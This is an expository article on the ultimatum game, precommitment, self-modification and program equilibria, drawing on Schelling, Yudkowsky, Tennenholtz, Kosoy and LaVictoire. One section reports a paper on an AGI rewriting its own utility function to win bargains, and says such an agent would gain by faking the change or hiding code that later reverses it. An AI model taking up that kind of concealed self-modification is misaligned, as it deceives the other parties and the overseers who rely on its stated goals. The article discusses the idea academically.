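# Rigid rejection rules in bargaining: precommitment, self-modification and program equilibrium in the ultimatum game

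## The ultimatum game between players who can read each other's programs

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter puts up $10 for two players to divide. One player, the Proposer, offers a split. If the other player, the Responder, accepts, they divide the money that way. Otherwise, both get nothing. They play once and cannot haggle. Below, an "offer" means the amount that goes to the Responder, in whole dollars from $1 to $9, and the Proposer keeps the rest.

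Situations like the ultimatum game are common, though its rules are artificial. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky 2016), a page originally on the reference site Arbital and now on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a town with one used car for sale and one person who wants it. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale at any price in between creates $3,000 of gain for the two to share. If the buyer credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300, the seller must choose between a tenth of the gain and no sale, which is equivalent to being offered $1 out of $10. Real buyers and sellers also make counteroffers and have reputations to protect, which the ultimatum game leaves out.

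How a rational Responder should answer a low offer depends in large part on whether the Proposer can predict that answer. In the extreme case, each player can read the other's whole decision procedure, the way a programmer reads code.

### Why a self-interested Responder accepts $1

Suppose first that the Responder cares only about its own money and decides after seeing the offer. If offered $1, it accepts, because refusing brings nothing and there is no second round in which a refusal could earn it more. It would accept any larger offer for the same reason. A Proposer who is equally selfish and knows all this offers $1 and keeps $9.

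People in laboratory experiments tend to depart from the $1 answer. Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan (2023) report in *Ultimatum game* that proposers typically offer around 30–40% of the sum and that responders tend to refuse offers below 20–25%. The $1 answer is a claim about what self-interested players should do, and it needs a stronger assumption than it may seem to.

The basic solution concept in game theory is the Nash equilibrium: a combination of strategies, one per player, such that no player would gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. A strategy here is a complete plan, so the Responder's strategy includes its answers to offers that never come. Aleksanyan and colleagues work through a version of the game with only two possible offers. With $1 and $5 as the two, the payoffs are as follows, the Proposer's money first. (The table leaves out the perverse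 plan of taking $1 but refusing $5.)

| | Responder accepts both | Responder accepts only $5 | Responder refuses both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer offers $1 | $9, $1 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |
| Proposer offers $5 | $5, $5 | $5, $5 | $0, $0 |

Two of the six cells are Nash equilibria. One is the selfish outcome at the top left. In the other, the Proposer offers $5 and the Responder plans to accept only $5. If the Proposer offered $1 instead, it would get nothing rather than $5, and the Responder can't earn more than $5 by changing its plan. The Responder loses nothing by planning to refuse $1, because the Proposer doesn't offer $1.

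The same reasoning works in the full game for every threshold from $1 to $9. If the Responder plans to refuse anything below $9, the Proposer's best reply is to offer $9 and keep $1, and that too is a Nash equilibrium. So Nash equilibrium alone does not determine how the players divide the money.

Game theorists usually address this problem by requiring subgame perfection, a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium. According to the economics site Econlib, Reinhard Selten introduced it in 1965 to eliminate economically unreasonable equilibria. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onward. A combination of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. After an offer of $1, the Responder can only choose between $1 and nothing, and refusing is the worse choice. The plan to accept only $5 therefore cannot be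 part of a subgame perfect equilibrium. It contains a non-credible threat, one that the Responder would have no reason to carry out if the Proposer offered $1. In the two-offer game, the only subgame perfect outcome is that the Proposer offers $1 and the Responder accepts.

### What three decision theories recommend

Subgame perfection assumes that the Responder will make a new choice after receiving the offer, considering only the consequences from that point on. Whether a rational agent should choose that way is a question for decision theory. The theories at issue all recommend maximizing expected utility, which for an action *a* is the sum, over the possible outcomes *o*, of U(*o*) · P(*o* if *a*), but they disagree about how to interpret the "if".

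Under causal decision theory, the Responder should accept $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome, rather than mere evidence of one. The Responder should therefore treat as fixed whatever its act cannot influence. The Proposer has already made the offer, and refusing it will not cause a better one.

Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability of an outcome given that one has done *a*. It disagrees with causal decision theory about Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would also take an open box holding $1,000. Evidential theorists recommend taking only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that it contains $1,000,000, while causal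 theorists recommend taking both. Like the causal Responder, the evidential Responder accepts an offer of $1. Responders who refuse low offers probably get better ones, but this Responder has already seen its offer, so refusing can no longer be evidence about the offer's size.

Logical decision theory is a family of theories on which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure, counting the effect on others who predict that procedure. In Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, the agent chooses a policy, which maps everything it might observe to an action. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility, supposing that its procedure outputs that policy, and follows it. A Responder of this kind chooses its answers to all nine possible offers at once, and those answers affect the offer if the Proposer has worked them out in advance, so the Responder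 need not accept $1. Against a causal Proposer who can predict it perfectly, it refuses everything below $9 and gets $9. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has derived a formal solution for two logical decision theorists facing each other.

Turning down money that has already been offered seems strange, and the usual defence is an example called Parfit's hitchhiker. In *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper on one of the logical decision theories, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take the agent to town in return for a promise of $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, causal and evidential agents see nothing to gain by paying. They know this beforehand, so they cannot promise honestly, and the driver leaves them in the desert. An agent that would pay gets the ride. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind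 oneself to pay, it is also rational to pay without being bound.

Causal decision theorists can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does for Newcomb's problem, that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition in advance even though the act it later produces is irrational. Functional decision theory also has a technical gap. A functional decision theorist has to ask what would follow if a fixed procedure had an output that it logically cannot have, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack a satisfactory account of such reasoning.

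The hitchhiker case is an imperfect analogy for the ultimatum game. The driver and a hitchhiker who pays both gain from meeting, but a Responder that refuses everything below $9 only shifts money away from the Proposer, who would be better off if such Responders did not exist.

### Binding oneself in advance

A Responder who rejects the logical theories can still get some of their benefits by precommitment, binding oneself in advance to an action one would not choose when the time came. The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the study of bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls starting from the idea that in bargaining "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) credits Selten with later formalizing Schelling's ideas about credible threats and limiting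 one's own alternatives.

Before the offer comes, a Responder in the $10 game might sign a contract to pay a third party $20 if it accepts less than $9. Accepting $1 would then leave it $19 worse off than refusing. The threat to refuse is now credible by Selten's test, because the contract has changed the payoffs. But the contract helps the Responder only if the Proposer learns of it before making the offer.

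Self-modification achieves the same end without a contract. The agent replaces its decision procedure with another, possibly much simpler, which makes its choices from then on. This is hard for a human to do and harder to prove to anyone else, but a computer program can do it by rewriting some code. Causal decision theory even recommends self-modification in some cases. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal agent that can modify itself should do so, in order to stop using causal decision theory in future Newcomb-like dilemmas. Similarly, a causal Responder might turn itself into a rule that refuses everything below $9, if it expected the Proposer to read the rule and give in.

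### Program games

To say exactly when such a rule benefits the player who adopts it, we need a game in which the players choose procedures. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then acts. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, trace the idea back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz (2004) supplied the equilibrium concept in *Program Equilibrium*, starting from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also count company bylaws and government constitutions as examples of programs.

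Tennenholtz's players act simultaneously, but in the ultimatum game the Responder moves second, so its program needs the offer as an additional input. Let *P* be the set of programs the Proposer may submit and *R* the set the Responder may submit.

- A Proposer program *p* takes the text of the Responder's program *r* and returns an offer *x* = *p*(*r*), a whole number from 1 to 9.
- A Responder program *r* takes the text of *p* and the offer *x*, and returns *r*(*p*, *x*), which is either "accept" or "reject".

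If the output is "accept", the payoffs are U_P(*p*, *r*) = 10 − *x* for the Proposer and U_R(*p*, *r*) = *x* for the Responder. Otherwise both are zero. Where programs randomize, expected payoffs take the place of these amounts. A pair (*p\**, *r\**) is a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of this game:

U_P(*p\**, *r\**) ≥ U_P(*p*, *r\**) for every *p* in *P*, and

U_R(*p\**, *r\**) ≥ U_R(*p\**, *r*) for every *r* in *R*.

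The programs also have to finish running. Two programs that each begin by simulating the other never produce an output, so Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, and Duclaux and colleagues allow only sets of programs in which every pair halts.

The simplest Responder programs ignore *p*. A threshold rule accepts an offer if and only if it is at least a fixed amount. T9 accepts only $9 or more, and T5 only $5 or more.

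Program games differ from ordinary ones in the second inequality. When a Responder in the ordinary game considers a different plan, it holds the offer fixed. In the program game it holds the Proposer's *program* fixed, and that program may make a different offer to a different Responder, so *p\**(*r*) need not equal *p\**(*r\**). The Responder can therefore change the offer it receives by choosing its program. The objection about non-credible threats also no longer applies once the programs are submitted, because T9 rejects an offer of a dollar and no selfish Responder is left to reconsider. Which program to submit remains an open question.

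The standard illustration comes from the prisoner's dilemma. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes a version in which each of two players either takes $1 (defects) or gives the other $3 (cooperates). Defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with $1 each when they could have had $3 each. Suppose instead that both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to mine, otherwise defect". Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets $3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that program games support a wide range of other outcomes too. Oesterheld points out that this arrangement is brittle,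 because one extra space in one of the programs would make both defect.

In the ultimatum game, the awkward opponent is a much cruder program that makes no comparisons. Near the end of the Arbital page, Yudkowsky imagines a Proposer facing "a robot whose code says to reject all offers below $9". The robot is running T9. Any offer from $1 to $8 leaves the Proposer with nothing and an offer of $9 leaves it with $1, so a selfish Proposer that takes the robot as given should offer $9. Yudkowsky advises offering $9 no more than 55% of the time if the Proposer thinks that someone designed the robot, even though the Proposer gives up a guaranteed $1 every time it offers less.

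## How an agent gains by turning itself into a simple rule

The robot that rejects every offer below $9 may once have been an ordinary agent. Suppose the Responder is a causal decision theorist that can rewrite its own code, and the Proposer will read that code before making an offer. The Responder can then reason as follows:

1. If it keeps its present code, the Proposer will see that it accepts anything better than nothing, and will offer $1.
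2. If it replaces the code with T9, a selfish Proposer will offer $9, because any lower offer earns it nothing.
3. Becoming T9 is therefore worth an extra $8, provided the Responder does it before the Proposer looks.

The Proposer here is a yielding proposer, which reads the Responder's program and offers the smallest amount that program will accept. A Responder with a threshold rule set at *k* dollars gets exactly *k* dollars from this Proposer, so it does best with the highest threshold.

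None of this requires logical decision theory, because the rewriting comes before the offer and causes the offer. But Kosoy (2015) points out in *Superrationality in arbitrary games* that self-modification doesn't help a causal agent in Newcomb's problem if it begins only after the predictor has inspected the agent. Likewise, a Responder that becomes T9 after the Proposer has read its old code will receive an offer of $1 and refuse it.

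### Who wins when different decision theorists meet

In the ordinary game, the Proposer moves first and keeps $9. When the Proposer can read programs, the Responder in effect moves first by choosing a program. Yudkowsky works out who benefits when agents with different decision theories know each other's algorithms. The table gives the offer the Responder receives.

| | Causal or evidential Responder | Logical Responder |
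| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal or evidential Proposer | $1 | $9 |
| Logical Proposer | $1 | no derived solution |

The logical agents in these examples can work by searching for proofs. A logical Responder first looks for a proof that some policy earns it $10. It finds none, then proves that refusing every offer below $9 earns it $9. The causal Proposer simulates this Responder's answer to every offer and therefore offers $9. A logical Proposer can use the same kind of search to prove that it can keep $9 against a causal Responder.

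A causal Responder has to become T9 to get what a logical one gets without rewriting anything.

When two logical agents meet, each would like to have bound itself first. Yudkowsky calls this "precommitment warfare" and sees no obvious advantage for either side. He adds that the Proposer must not offer $9 on seeing the Responder turn itself into T9, because otherwise the Responder will turn itself into T9. So a logical Proposer has a reason not to yield, and if it doesn't yield, T9 earns nothing.

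### What the rule needs in order to work

Even a yielding Proposer gives T9 its $9 only if the Proposer sees the rule, the Responder cannot take it back, and the rule does not change in response to the Proposer's own program.

An example in Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) shows why a commitment must be visible. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in total, including the lost bet, so he would rather not buy. The seller must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But if the seller doesn't know about the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility without gaining anything.

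Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the first mover's advantage. By the same reasoning, a Proposer in the ultimatum game who is convinced it faces T9 would dismiss a contrary reading as an error and offer $9 anyway. The Responder would then get $9 without installing T9, so it would have no reason to install it. van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out randomized strategies. If these are allowed and the noise is small, his game always has an equilibrium close to the one under perfect observation.

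A small cost of observing a commitment can do similar damage. Morgan and Vardy (2013) showed in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games, such a cost makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if nobody could observe the leader's action. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studied contracts in which borrowers differ in how tempted they are to default and lenders can't see the difference. Every borrower then does only as well as the most tempted one would if lenders knew its type. None of these models is about programs playing the ultimatum game, but they suggest that a Responder should want its rule to be easy to read, at little cost to the Proposer.

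The commitment must be irrevocable, which is a particular problem for contracts. If a contract makes the Responder owe a third party $20 for accepting less than $9, the third party doesn't expect to collect, because the Responder will refuse such offers. The Proposer could therefore pay the third party 50 cents to cancel the contract, and then offer $1. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet, and suggested that betting with many people might make it too expensive to bring them all into the negotiation. T9 has no third party to pay off, but if its code included a routine to restore the old Responder once an offer had arrived, a Proposer that found the routine would offer $1.

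Finally, T9 ignores the Proposer's program. If a Responder demanded $9 but settled for $1 from any Proposer whose code never offers more, Proposers would have a reason to adopt such code. Schelling similarly argues that a bargainer who is known to be unreachable has an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't deter him from making his own. The drawback is that T9 can't adapt, so it gets nothing from a Proposer that always offers $5, while the causal agent it replaced would have taken the $5.

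### Why simplicity helps

To predict T9, a Proposer has to understand only one comparison. More sophisticated programs can be hard to predict, even for people who can read their code. Duclaux and colleagues discuss DupocBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates with cooperative opponents and that nobody can exploit. It is not immediately clear what DupocBot plays against a copy of itself. T9 also avoids the endless loop in which two programs simulate each other, since it doesn't simulate anything.

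Schelling similarly recommends that threats between people leave as little room as possible for judgment when the time comes to carry them out. If the limits are vague, the threatened party will realize that both sides will want to avoid the damage when that time comes. In his example from 1950, the agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. But it had not fixed the base figures, and fixing them would take judgment. Nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, so the plan wasn't convincing.

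A simple rule also leaves the Proposer little to bargain with. When an agent has many aims, others have many things they can threaten or offer in exchange. T9 responds only to the size of the offer, so arguments, side payments and counter-threats have no effect on it.

It is still strange that an agent can do better by becoming less capable. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) argues that being manifestly rational is not always an advantage, and that one may rationally wish for the power to suspend some of one's rational capacities. In one of his examples, a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A person could also evade extortion by drugging his brain or breaking the hand he signs checks with. Even so, Schelling grants that the idea of making one's responses automatic seems "a hard one to swallow".

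Part of the puzzle is explained by who chose the rule. A capable agent had to predict the Proposer and pick T9 over T5 before it could safely stop thinking. But a rule that nobody chose can also win. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, a post on LessWrong, considers a symmetrical game in which two players each name a whole number of dollars. If the total is at most $10, each gets what it named, and otherwise both get nothing. One possible player is a rock with "$9" painted on it.

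No agent does best against every opponent. If an agent always names $1 against the $9 rock, the rock gets $9. The agent can average at most $5 against a copy of itself, so the rock does better against the agent than the agent's copy does. If the agent sometimes names more than $1 against the $9 rock, it averages less than $1, and a rock marked "$1" would have done better in its place.

This is a real limit on what a decision theory can promise, but it is no general argument for being a rock. One commenter pointed out that two $9 rocks get nothing from each other. Others objected that some of these contests are unfair tests, because the opponent responds to how an agent makes decisions as well as to what it does. The post's author answered that playing against another agent of one's own kind is a perfectly reasonable problem. ­

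### Bets, delegates and reputations

Self-modification is one of several ways to bind oneself, which differ in what they change. The house buyer's bet changes his payoffs but leaves him as he was. He still decides for himself, and would pay $17,000 if someone cancelled the bet.

Hiring a delegate gives the decision to someone else. In Schelling's account, the delegate may have instructions that it can't change in time, like a buyer whose board of directors has authorized $16,000 and will not meet again for months. Or it may have its own incentives, like an insurance company, which can threaten to sue more effectively than a private citizen can because it has to protect its reputation in later cases. A delegate with fixed instructions is the closest human equivalent of T9, although the Proposer may wonder whether the person who gave the instructions really can't be reached.

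A bargainer can stake its reputation on holding firm, so that conceding now would lose it future gains. A union that deals with many plants can say that conceding at one would weaken its position at all the others. This works only if outsiders can learn both the initial demand and the final outcome, and it doesn't help players who meet once and in private. Yudkowsky suggests that a reputation for refusing unfair offers could be a reputation for running a certain algorithm rather than for useful irrationality.

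Schelling argued mostly from examples. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) gives a formal version of his argument. Two players divide a sum of size 1 by announcing demands *z*₁ and *z*₂ at the same time. If the demands add up to more than 1, each player chooses whether to stick to its demand or back down and accept what the other's demand leaves. A player that backs down incurs a penalty that grows with the amount it concedes. The penalty might come from angry voters, a delegate's contract or loss of face. If both players stick to their demands, they start again after a delay.

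In the simplest version, player *i* pays *k*ᵢ for each unit it concedes. Suppose that the players are equally patient and that they avoid any course of play that both would want to renegotiate. They then agree at once, on a division that satisfies

*k*₂/(1 + *k*₁) ≤ *z*₂/*z*₁ ≤ (1 + *k*₂)/*k*₁.

If each player's cost of backing down is 1, player 1 gets between a third and two thirds of the sum. If player 1's cost doubles while the other's stays the same, it gets between a half and three quarters. So a player gains by raising its own cost of backing down, as Schelling claimed.

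Dutta's model also shows why harsh demands can fail. A player left with almost nothing has no room to back down, so an extreme demand strengthens the other side's commitment. As both players' costs of backing down become very large, equally patient players divide the sum in proportion to those costs. To get $9 out of $10, a player would need costs nine times as high as the other's. T9 does so well in the ultimatum game because the Responder can't back down at all and a yielding proposer has no commitment of its own.

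### Agents that change what they want

An agent could also keep its intelligence and change its goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can rewrite its utility function, the measure of how much it values each outcome. They expect it to do so if the change serves its *old* goals. This usually requires that the AGI cares how other agents treat it, and that those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

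Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can sometimes serve its old goals best by changing them, because other agents respond to the goals themselves. In those cases, the agent cannot follow the best course of action and also keep its goals.

In the paper's bargaining example, two agents divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one would suffer enormous disutility from getting less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. If both have this utility function, both get nothing. The example is not a prediction that an AGI would adopt this particular function, since nobody knows what negotiations it will expect to face.

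An agent like this has more trouble than T9 convincing others, because it would do better still, by its old goals, if it could fake the change or hide a program that later reversed it. Other agents know this and will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues therefore predict that many AGIs would converge on utility functions that others can easily verify in their code, so simplicity is useful here too. Reputation becomes less reliable, because an agent that has publicly broken its word can rewrite itself so that future partners believe it. It therefore has less to lose by breaking its word.

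### Restricting what an agent may become

If one player can rewrite itself, the other probably can too. Kosoy considers the case where all the players are causal agents that can read each other's code and choose what program to become. If they may choose any program, far too many outcomes are stable.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player either takes $1 or gives the other $3. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates with probability 10% if the other program begins with the same code, and otherwise always defects. Each player then earns $1.20 on average. A player that switches to a different program gets at most $1, so neither switches, although full cooperation would have earned them $3 each. The same construction works for other probabilities.

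Kosoy describes such a program as an infinite tower of threats. The first is to defect against anyone who doesn't cooperate with the required probability, the second is to defect against anyone who doesn't make the first threat, and so on. Her remedy is to cut the tower off at a finite height. Players choose ordinary actions at the bottom level. At each level above, they choose programs that respond only to what the other side does one level below. Nothing enforces the topmost threat, so players have no reason to make it. That leaves the threat below it unenforced, and the same reasoning then removes each threat down to the bottom.

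She also requires an equilibrium to survive small random mistakes, where mistakes that hurt the player more are much rarer than those that hurt less. She believes, but does not prove, that under these restrictions, adding one level of programs above the basic game makes mutual cooperation the only outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. The surviving programs would respond to cooperation with cooperation, and almost always to defection with defection.

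Kosoy doesn't work through the ultimatum game. Her restrictions would allow T9, because they let a program do the same thing whatever the other side does. But they would apply the same stability test to the Proposer's program as to the Responder's, and T9 is worth adopting only if the Proposer's program keeps yielding to it.

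## In what sense the arrangement is unstable

If a Proposer gives T9 its $9, every Responder has a reason to become T9. Yudkowsky objects that if a Proposer allows unfair splits with simple algorithms, a self-modifying agent can turn itself into such an algorithm, and the "corresponding program equilibrium would be unstable". He doesn't specify which pair of programs he means, and the claim is true only of some pairs. T9 and a Proposer that gives in to it do form a program equilibrium.

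### Twelve pairs of programs

A small menu of programs is enough to check the claim. The Proposer can choose among four:

- The yielding program offers the smallest amount that the Responder's program will accept.
- The fair-but-yielding program offers $5 to a Responder that deliberates about offers, but treats a bare threshold rule as the yielding program does.
- The capped program offers $5 to any Responder that accepts $5. It meets a demand for $9 with probability 0.55 and otherwise offers $5.
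- The always-$5 program ignores the Responder's code.

The Responder can remain an ordinary causal agent, which deliberates about each offer and then accepts anything, or it can turn itself into T5 or T9.

The payoffs below are an original calculation from the rules of the program game, not a published result. The Proposer's payoff is listed first. The amounts for the capped program against T9 are averages.

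| | Accepts anything | T5 | T9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yielding | $9, $1 | $5, $5 | $1, $9 |
| Fair but yielding | $5, $5 | $5, $5 | $1, $9 |
| Capped | $5, $5 | $5, $5 | $0.55, $4.95 |
| Always $5 | $5, $5 | $5, $5 | $0, $0 |

A cell is an equilibrium if the Proposer can't gain by moving to another row and the Responder can't gain by moving to another column.

No cell in the left column is an equilibrium. Against a Responder that accepts anything, every Proposer would rather yield and keep $9. But once the Proposer yields, the Responder can raise its share from $1 to $9 by becoming T9.

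Against T5, all four Proposer programs earn $5, so the Proposer has no reason to switch. In the top two rows, the Responder does have a reason to switch, because T9 would earn $9. T9 averages only $4.95 against the capped program and earns nothing against the always-$5 program. So T5 is in equilibrium with the capped and always-$5 programs, and each player earns $5.

Against T9, the Proposer does best by offering $9 and keeping $1, as both yielding programs do. The Responder already gets the largest possible offer, so both yielding programs are in equilibrium with T9. The capped program and T9 are not in equilibrium, because the Proposer averages 55 cents and would get $1 by yielding. The Responder would also gain 5 cents by switching to T5. When the always-$5 program is paired with T9, both players get nothing, and either could do better by giving way.

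That makes four equilibria, two with an even split and two that give the Responder $9. Adding more programs to the menu doesn't remove them, as long as the capped program also deters demands for $6, $7 and $8. No program can earn more than $5 against T5 or more than $1 against T9, and no Responder can get more than $5 from a program that always offers $5. To deter the three additional demands, the capped program must meet them no more than 5/6, 5/7 and 5/8 of the time respectively, and it needs similar limits for Responders that randomize their answers.

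The even split needs a suitable program on both sides. T5 stops the Proposer from offering $1, and the cap or the fixed offer stops the Responder from holding out for $9.

### What "unstable" can mean

Yudkowsky's claim is clearly true of the fair-but-yielding program when it meets T5 or a deliberating Responder. The two players split the money evenly, which looks fair, but the Responder can gain $4 by becoming T9. He probably has this case in mind, since he describes an agent that modifies itself to exploit such a Proposer. Strictly speaking, though, the pair is not an equilibrium, even an unstable one, because the Responder can gain by switching.

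After the Responder has become T9, neither player has a better program to switch to. The outcome is bad for the Proposer but stable by the usual definition.

The arrangement would not survive if the Proposer could replace its program before the Responder chose. Suppose the Proposer submits its program first and the Responder reads it before picking its own. A Proposer that submits the yielding program ends up with $1, while one that submits the capped or the always-$5 program ends up with $5. Game theorists call the solution of such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader picks what is best for itself, given that the follower will then pick what is best for itself. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld compares this to one-way transparency, as when an auctioneer publishes the algorithm that will decide who wins.

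However, moving first does not protect fairness. A Proposer that can submit its program first does even better with one that always offers $1, because the Responder's best reply is then to accept. That program and a Responder that accepts $1 also form a program equilibrium, with $9 for the Proposer and $1 for the Responder, which is the mirror image of T9 against a yielding Proposer.

Another test of stability is whether an equilibrium survives small mistakes. Suppose that a Responder who means to submit T5 occasionally submits one of the other two programs by accident. The Proposer then strictly prefers to yield. Yielding earns the Proposer $9 instead of $5 against a Responder that accidentally accepts anything, and $1 instead of 55 cents or nothing against an accidental T9. But if the Proposer yields, the Responder should submit T9.

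In the table, the only equilibrium that survives mistakes of this kind is the yielding program against T9, which is the outcome Yudkowsky wants to avoid. This standard test of stability also eliminates the traditional answer, in which the Proposer always offers $1 and the Responder accepts anything. Kosoy's requirement that an equilibrium survive rare mistakes would have the same effect here.

The yielding program is, by construction, a best reply to every threshold rule, so the Proposer can't gain by refusing T9 as long as the Responder's program stays fixed. Refusing makes sense only if the Proposer's program influences which program the Responder adopts, because the Responder either sees it first or predicts it. Logical decision theory takes that prediction into account, while Nash equilibrium doesn't. The disagreement about T9 is therefore mostly about whether to count this influence,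 since both sides can accept the payoffs in the table.

T9 is a risky choice for the Responder because it earns money only against Proposers who yield, while T5 earns $5 from all four programs. If a fraction *y* of Proposers yield and the rest always offer $5, T9 averages 9*y* dollars, so it earns more than T5 only if more than 5/9 (about 56%) of Proposers yield.

If the rest use the capped program instead, T9 averages 9*y* + 4.95(1 − *y*). This exceeds $5 when *y* is greater than 1/81, or a little over 1%, so a cap of 55% deters T9 only if almost no Proposers yield. A lower cap would still deter T9 if more Proposers yielded, but a Proposer using it would earn less when it met T9. How *y* would change over time is a question for evolutionary models.

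### Every split can be an equilibrium

In the ordinary game, any threshold from $1 to $9, not just $5 or $9, can be part of a Nash equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes remains an equilibrium in the program game when each player submits a program that always takes that player's equilibrium action. So there are at least nine program equilibria, one for each whole number *k* from 1 to 9, in which the Proposer always offers *k* dollars and the Responder accepts only *k* or more.

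Tennenholtz proved a much broader result, a version of what game theorists call a folk theorem. It uses the idea of a threat point, the payoff to which the other players can hold player *i* if they do their worst and *i* replies as well as it can:

*v*ᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over *i*'s strategies of *u*ᵢ).

Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. A set of payoffs is feasible if some combination of strategies produces it, where players may randomize independently, and individually rational if every player gets at least its threat point.

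The proof extends the program that cooperates only with copies of itself. All players submit the same text, which lists the part each of them should play and a punishment for each possible deviator. If the texts match, each player plays their listed part. If player *i*'s text differs, the others play the strategies that hold *i* to *v*ᵢ. Player *i* was already getting at least that much, so *i* gains nothing by submitting a different text.

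The theorem applies to the $10 game if we treat the Responder's complete plan of answers as its strategy. The Responder can hold the Proposer to $0 by refusing every offer, but the Proposer can hold the Responder only to $1, the smallest offer the rules allow, because the Responder can always accept it. (If the rules allowed an offer of $0, both threat points would be $0.) Every split from $9 for the Proposer and $1 for the Responder to the reverse meets the conditions.

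Some absurd outcomes are also equilibria. Suppose the Proposer offers $5 and the Responder accepts one time in five, so each averages $1. If the Proposer submits a different program, the Responder refuses every offer, and if the Responder submits a different program, the Proposer offers $1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, even though together they waste an average of $8 out of $10.

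Unequal arrangements can persist in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. In the version with payoffs of $1 and $3, Oesterheld describes an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. The first averages $1.80 and the second $3.40. The first player doesn't cooperate less, because the other's program would then always defect, leaving the first with at most $1.

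Program equilibrium therefore does no more to determine the division than Nash equilibrium does in the ordinary game. It rules out some pairs of programs, such as the fair-but-yielding program with T5, but none of the nine splits.

### Programs that prove things about each other

Demanding more than equilibrium might narrow the field. Much of the research since Tennenholtz has looked for equilibria that don't depend on the exact text of the programs. In 2014, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues pointed out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* that the older equilibria are fragile. Howard and McAfee had independently proposed a program that cooperates only with copies of itself. Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee used the language of recursion theory, so the two programs would have defected against each other.

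LaVictoire and colleagues studied programs that reason about what an opponent does. Their program FairBot searches for a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the formal system proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets FairBot. Each looks for a proof about the other's behaviour, which depends on whether the other finds a proof about the first. Both cooperating and both defecting seem consistent. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Let P be any statement. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.

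Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. This implication can itself be proved in the formal system from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages.

One weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for this second proof in a slightly stronger formal system, because otherwise it couldn't cooperate with its own copies. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

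LaVictoire and colleagues defend taking advantage of such opponents with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold could be said to face a prisoner's dilemma with the virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

These programs assume unlimited time for finding proofs, but the idea also works with a limited search. DupocBot, for instance, searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) showed in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that DupocBot cooperates with itself if the limit is large enough. They also found that some programs of this kind give others an incentive to be legible, without becoming exploitable themselves. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked their framework for such programs with the proof assistant Lean.

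Using proofs makes an equilibrium less sensitive to how the programs are written, but it doesn't favour a fair equilibrium. Two FairBots cooperate because each searches for a proof that the other cooperates. Oesterheld points out that the same construction works with cooperation and defection swapped. If each program defects when it can prove that the other defects, and cooperates otherwise, both will defect.

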